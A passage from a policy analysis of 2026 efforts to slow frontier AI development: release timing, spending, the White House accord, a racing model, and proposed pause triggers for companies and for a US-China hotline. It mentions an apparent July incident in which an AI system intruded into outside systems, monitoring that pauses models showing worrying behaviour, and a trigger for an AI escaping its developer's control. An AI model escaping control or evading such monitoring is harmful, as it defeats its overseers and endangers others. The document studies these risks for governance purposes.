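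The eight actions came from only a few organisations, all reacting to the same events, so they can't show how often a warning would work in another year.

### Whether releases and spending slowed

OpenAI's releases did not slow after the July warnings, though release dates are only a rough measure of its pace. GPT-5.5 was out by April and GPT-5.6 by July. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, and GPT-6 Cyber was out by 6 November. The gap between releases was about three months before the warnings and about two months afterwards.

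Three days after the Astra release, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Two days later, OpenAI announced that an even stronger, unreleased model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* covers all three events.

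Anthropic showed more restraint. It delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The same article cites a November finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A pause of a few weeks makes less difference to a company whose research is speeding up.

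Spending did not fall either. In October, after most of the warnings, the four largest buyers of data centres still planned to increase their spending by 80%. Data centres take years to plan and build, so spending would respond slowly even if everyone believed a warning. Fundraising can respond faster, and the evidence on it is mixed. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in late September, but Altman delayed its stock-market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

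Investors may be more tolerant of a short delay than executives fear. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since other news also moves share prices, but the announcement didn't cause a collapse.

### Reasons to expect a response

Only a few organisations would have to act on a warning about AI. Three American companies make the strongest publicly available models, and the White House accord needed only six signatures. A diplomat trying to prevent a civil war, by contrast, may have to deal with dozens of armed groups, some of them hard to contact.

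The people receiving the warnings are also unusually worried. Research on conflict warnings found that leaders listen to people they know and whose outlook they share, and many of the people warning AI companies' leaders are their own senior staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' statement within hours. Experts also support pausing in principle. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for pauses triggered by safety evaluations, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

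The first steps require fairly little of companies. A company that lets in evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, and during a 14-day wait it can keep using its older models. Companies have also shown that they can stop training at short notice and start again, which they might have called impossible a year earlier.

One company's response can also spread to others. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. About two weeks after Anthropic committed to outside evaluators, the White House accord called for all six companies to use an outside auditor or evaluator. Amodei's essay may not have caused this, since the essay and the accord both followed the same incidents.

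### Reasons to doubt it

Every company fears falling behind. The employees' statement says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are usually only a few months apart. Six weeks is a large part of such a lead. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

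Anthropic's 14-day wait shows how this fear weakens a response, since Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. If every wait delayed progress by its full length, six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

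The comparison also depends on how often new models appear. If a company trains a stronger model every 60 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of capability research about a quarter of the time. A 60-day wait would keep it out until its successor was ready, so the company's researchers would always be using a model one generation old.

Another difficulty is that the people giving the warnings are also building the technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares days before its June report. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit the leader. The warnings may still be sincere and correct, but anyone who dislikes them has an easy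 reason to ignore them.

Companies' public statements can also differ from what they ask of lawmakers. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company trying to lead by example must stay near the front, which encourages its rivals to speed up as well. An independent monitor would help with the problem of companies' motives but could not remove the pressure to keep up.

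Nobody has authority over the whole race, but the US government has more power than it sometimes appears. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing what CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

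These interventions were fast but followed few public rules. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups were still asking the president on 9 September to publish the framework for federal reviews of frontier models, which supports his 2 June order. Companies can't prepare to follow a framework they haven't seen. The government's power also stops at the border, and some officials see that as a reason not to use it. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't.

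### Why the White House accord may not slow the race

Gan examines what the accord would do if companies behaved like rational competitors. In this scenario, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would wipe out the future profits of all three, and the first to finish has a better chance of winning the market.

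A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger it adds, because its two rivals bear the rest. A racing company will therefore accept another month of delay only if that month removes at least 8.3 points of danger on the model's scale. Under a rule that binds all three companies equally, 0.25 points is enough, because none can get ahead by refusing to wait. Most of the difference comes from competition for the market.

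The accord sets no limit on how much computing power a company may use for capability research, so this calculation stays the same. The next table compares the accord with other policies, based on the model's results.

| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One almost stops capability research | 57% |
| All three race, but each spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
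| All three follow a common rule that delays them by at most 12 months | 47% |
| All three follow a common rule with no limit on the delay | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption, so the order of the rows matters more than the numbers. A moderate rule for everyone does more than almost complete restraint by one company. When one company nearly stops, its rivals still spend 35% of their computing power on capability research, down from 50%.

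The third row shows why the accord could still be useful. If its audits led companies to do much more safety work, the danger would fall, although the companies would offset part of the gain by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The model does not measure how well audits work. Companies in the model also set their speed once and never react to events, whereas real companies did react in 2026, at least for a few weeks.

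Persuading one AI company with a warning is much less useful than persuading several at once. A company that believes the warning sees more danger in moving fast, but it still considers only the share of that danger that it bears itself. A warning is more likely to cause a long slowdown if it triggers a rule that already binds the company's rivals.

### What a usable trigger needs

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that sets off an agreed action. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A trigger is predictable only if it specifies the condition, the action, what ends the action and who makes each decision.

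When a company pledges to act under a certain condition, people outside the company must be able to tell whether that condition has been met. OpenAI's safety policy pledges to pause development if risk reaches a "critical" level, until the company has better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the July incident might have reached that level, and that in late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Evidence from victims should also count, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

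The action a warning triggers should be specific enough to carry out without another debate. OpenAI's new monitoring tools, for example, alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. If the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, an automatic pause follows, so no executive has to decide then whether a delay is worth the money.

Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on a known date, but the company does not have to fix anything first. Its training delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security, so the delay depends on results, but the company judges its own work. A better rule would combine a minimum time with an outside check.

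An organisation that loses money from a pause should not decide alone whether to start or end it. In November, 第一财经 reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber with a cybersecurity rating of "critical". OpenAI may well have built the better controls its pledge requires, but its customers and rivals would have more reason to believe this if someone else had confirmed it.

### An example for companies

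The trigger below has two stages. A forecast leads only to an inspection, and any stronger response depends on what the inspectors find. The rules are a proposal, and the thresholds match the invented costs used earlier for graded responses.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| First condition | A monitor puts the chance that the company will weaken its safety policy this quarter and cite rivals at 15% or more |
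| First action | Outside evaluators check within seven days how long the company plans to test its next model |
| Second condition | The planned testing time is at least a third shorter than for the previous model, without a good technical reason |
| Second action | The company delays the release and does not use the model for capability research |
| What ends it | The evaluators confirm that the company has finished the tests its policy promised |
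| Longest delay | 60 days, unless the evaluators publish a reason to extend it |
| Who decides | The evaluators judge both conditions, and the independent board committee hears any appeal |

As in the earlier example, a 15% forecast justifies only an inspection, but cutting testing time would raise the chance enough to justify a delay.

At the error rates assumed earlier for a new monitor, a system covering six companies would trigger about eight inspections a year, and inspectors would find nothing in nearly seven of them. That is manageable if the evaluators already work inside the companies. The 60-day limit reduces the damage if the evaluators are wrong, and it keeps them from gaining an open-ended veto, which no company would accept.

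This trigger would also be more likely to catch the kind of internal warning that OpenAI executives reportedly ignored. Staff could take their concerns to the evaluators, who could start an inspection without an executive's permission once the forecast crossed the threshold.

Anthropic could adopt the rule immediately, because it already has outside evaluators and its board can change its safety policy. The other model developers that signed the accord could add the rule to the duties of their auditors and board committees. A company could promise to follow the rule only if two named rivals promise the same, which would reduce the fear of falling behind.

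Companies may not be free to agree on the pace of research. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support, and Gan notes that even regular meetings on safety standards may raise competition concerns. Identical public promises, made with the government's approval, would be legally safer than a private deal. Agreement would still be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that in October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three different proposals that the industry had discussed.

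Congress could make the trigger binding but has not done so. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the regulator could withhold approval until testing was complete. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, fits both stages better because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, companies would rely on voluntary rules until at least mid-2028. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator would probably have to judge a company against its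 own promises.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, which would let a state require the inspections first. This also matters for the trigger's design, because a company that obeyed the rule would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care and caused harm.

### An example for the United States and China

Washington and Beijing trust each other less than the companies trust one another, and neither would let the other inspect its leading developers. The first trigger they agree on should therefore be an event both can observe, and it should require an action both can check. The planned incident hotline is the obvious place to start.

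| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | An AI system escapes its developer's control and enters computers in the other country, whether or not it does any damage |
| Action | The developer's government notifies the other within 24 hours of finding out and sends the technical details needed to block the system |
| What ends it | Technical staff from both governments agree that the system is contained |
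| If they disagree | They hold daily calls for 14 days, then refer the matter to senior officials |
| Who decides | Either government can start the procedure |

Either government can start the process because the victim may find out first, as Hugging Face did. The condition includes escapes that do no damage, since a harmless escape could be the only warning before a harmful one. The government making the report does not have to say how capable the system is or how its developer trained it, because officials might otherwise keep quiet to avoid revealing a lead.

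The table leaves out a pause in training because neither government could currently confirm that the other had kept to one, and an accusation of cheating could do more damage than the original incident. If a government sends a warning with useful technical details, the other side can test them the same day.

The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for this in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They had not yet agreed on any limits to their arsenals, and the agreement didn't require either side to trust the other's intentions.

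The two presidents could adopt the AI version now by adding a deadline and a list of required details to the hotline arrangements. The American president would not need a new law to share such a warning, but the government would have to learn of an incident first. The bills before Congress could help by making companies report incidents to the government quickly. In September, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, said the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents.

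Trade disputes are the biggest threat to such an arrangement. Amodei supports cooperation with China on safety but also wants to maintain export controls, and Mowshowitz reports that he backs three bills to restrain China's AI development. Each new restriction would give Beijing a reason to stop answering. China's defence minister similarly declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The hotline would be more dependable if technical staff ran it and exchanged test messages every week, because they would notice an unanswered message before an emergency.
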